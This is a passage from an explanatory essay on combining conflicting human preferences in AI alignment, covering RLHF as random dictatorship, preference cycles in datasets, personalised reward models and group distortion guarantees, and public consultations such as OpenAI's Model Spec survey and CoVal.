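| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where majorities were narrower, but they were far from the theoretical worst case, in which random dictatorship can lose almost everything. That case requires a small group with very strong preferences and a large majority with weak preferences the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their data.

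Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained with RLHF has the same average effect as letting a randomly chosen labeller decide each question. If people choose consistently and each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question, this is random dictatorship. The result is compatible with the one about Borda scores because it describes a model that picks options with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. If developers push the training harder, the model nearly always picks the higher-scoring option instead.

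Averages hide large differences between people. Some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random. This was true under RLHF, random dictatorship and even the method that maximised total welfare. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences reduced the welfare of others.

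These calculations treat people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences. That is questionable, since someone may care about the answer but choose inconsistently because the question is difficult. In the kidney data, people changed their answer 6.9 percent of the time when they saw the same question again. The food data came from only 19 people, which is too few to show much about what a large population would want.

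### Cycles in preference data

Measuring how often people's preferences over AI answers form cycles is hard, because several people must judge the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset as the first with such overlap. In this dataset, which supplied the chatbot answers for the August tests, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. There seems to be no published count of cycles in these or other human judgements of AI answers. Even with ten people per prompt, many apparent cycles and ties would be due to chance.

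The available counts of cycles in this area come from language models and performance measures, not people. *Close and Sort* (2026) used language models as judges and found at least one three-way cycle in 34.7 percent of 3,600 profiles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a test for language models. Both counted a profile or subject as cyclic if it contained even one cycle, so their figures are not comparable with the 0.06 percent of three-party sets that formed cycles in election surveys. There is also less reason to expect agreement among different measures of performance than among people who share a culture.

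The results also depend on which answers people are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that language models' usual answers are so alike that people's choices among them reveal little about what they want. The researchers therefore deliberately generated varied answers. Varied answers reveal more disagreement, and perhaps more cycles, than four paraphrases of the same answer.

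People who disagree about which answer is best may still find the same answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4 percent of the prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three, and for only 0.9 percent, no answer was. Three people per prompt are too few to represent a population, but the result suggests that picking a single winner discards a good deal of agreement.

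### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can give different users different answers. If it can tell which of the three blocs a user belongs to, it can give each user their favourite, and the majority cycle no longer matters. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a single moderate answer can hide that people's judgements form clusters with incompatible values.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to preserve such differences. Developers can train separate reward models for different groups, or a small set of models whose combined choices match the population's. A chatbot can then show several answers side by side, vary its answers, choose the reward model that best fits the user, or draft a statement that many people might accept, as the Habermas Machine does. Other methods represent each user's preferences as a mixture of a few common components, so developers can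 estimate them from a handful of the user's choices.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to groups that may overlap. Twenty groups can overlap in more than a million ways, too many to train a separate model for each. The method learns a single policy that uses each person's group memberships and guarantees every group the best possible distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more data. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

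This works well if group membership predicts what people want. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the old worst-case limit remains when membership reveals nothing about preferences.

Personalisation cannot settle decisions that affect several people. Two patients cannot receive the same kidney, however well an AI system knows what each wants, so a hospital needs one rule for choosing between them. The same is true when a user asks for help with something that could hurt someone else, because that person also has a stake in the answer. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised answers may reinforce people's existing views, and cite calls to limit personalisation. Any such limit would also be a common policy that people may disagree about.

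### Public input on how models should behave

Some developers have asked the public about these common policies. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants, and found that they largely agreed. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others, and set others aside as unworkable or contrary to its principles. It also released the data.

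OpenAI's survey concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and so avoided most of the difficulty of combining conflicting ones. This is a bigger limitation than the number of participants. If OpenAI had drawn 1,000 people at random, it could have estimated support for any one proposal to within about 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI also decided for itself which proposals to accept, so the survey was a form of consultation, and participants could not have worked out in advance how their answers would change the Model Spec.

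A later OpenAI project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected people's reasons as well as their choices. It paired contested prompts with lists of the values behind people's preferences. Scores based on these lists helped predict how people would rank answers that the researchers had not used to build them. Knowing the reasons is useful even when people agree, because they may want the same thing for contradictory reasons, like the people who all wanted the bridge in an earlier example.
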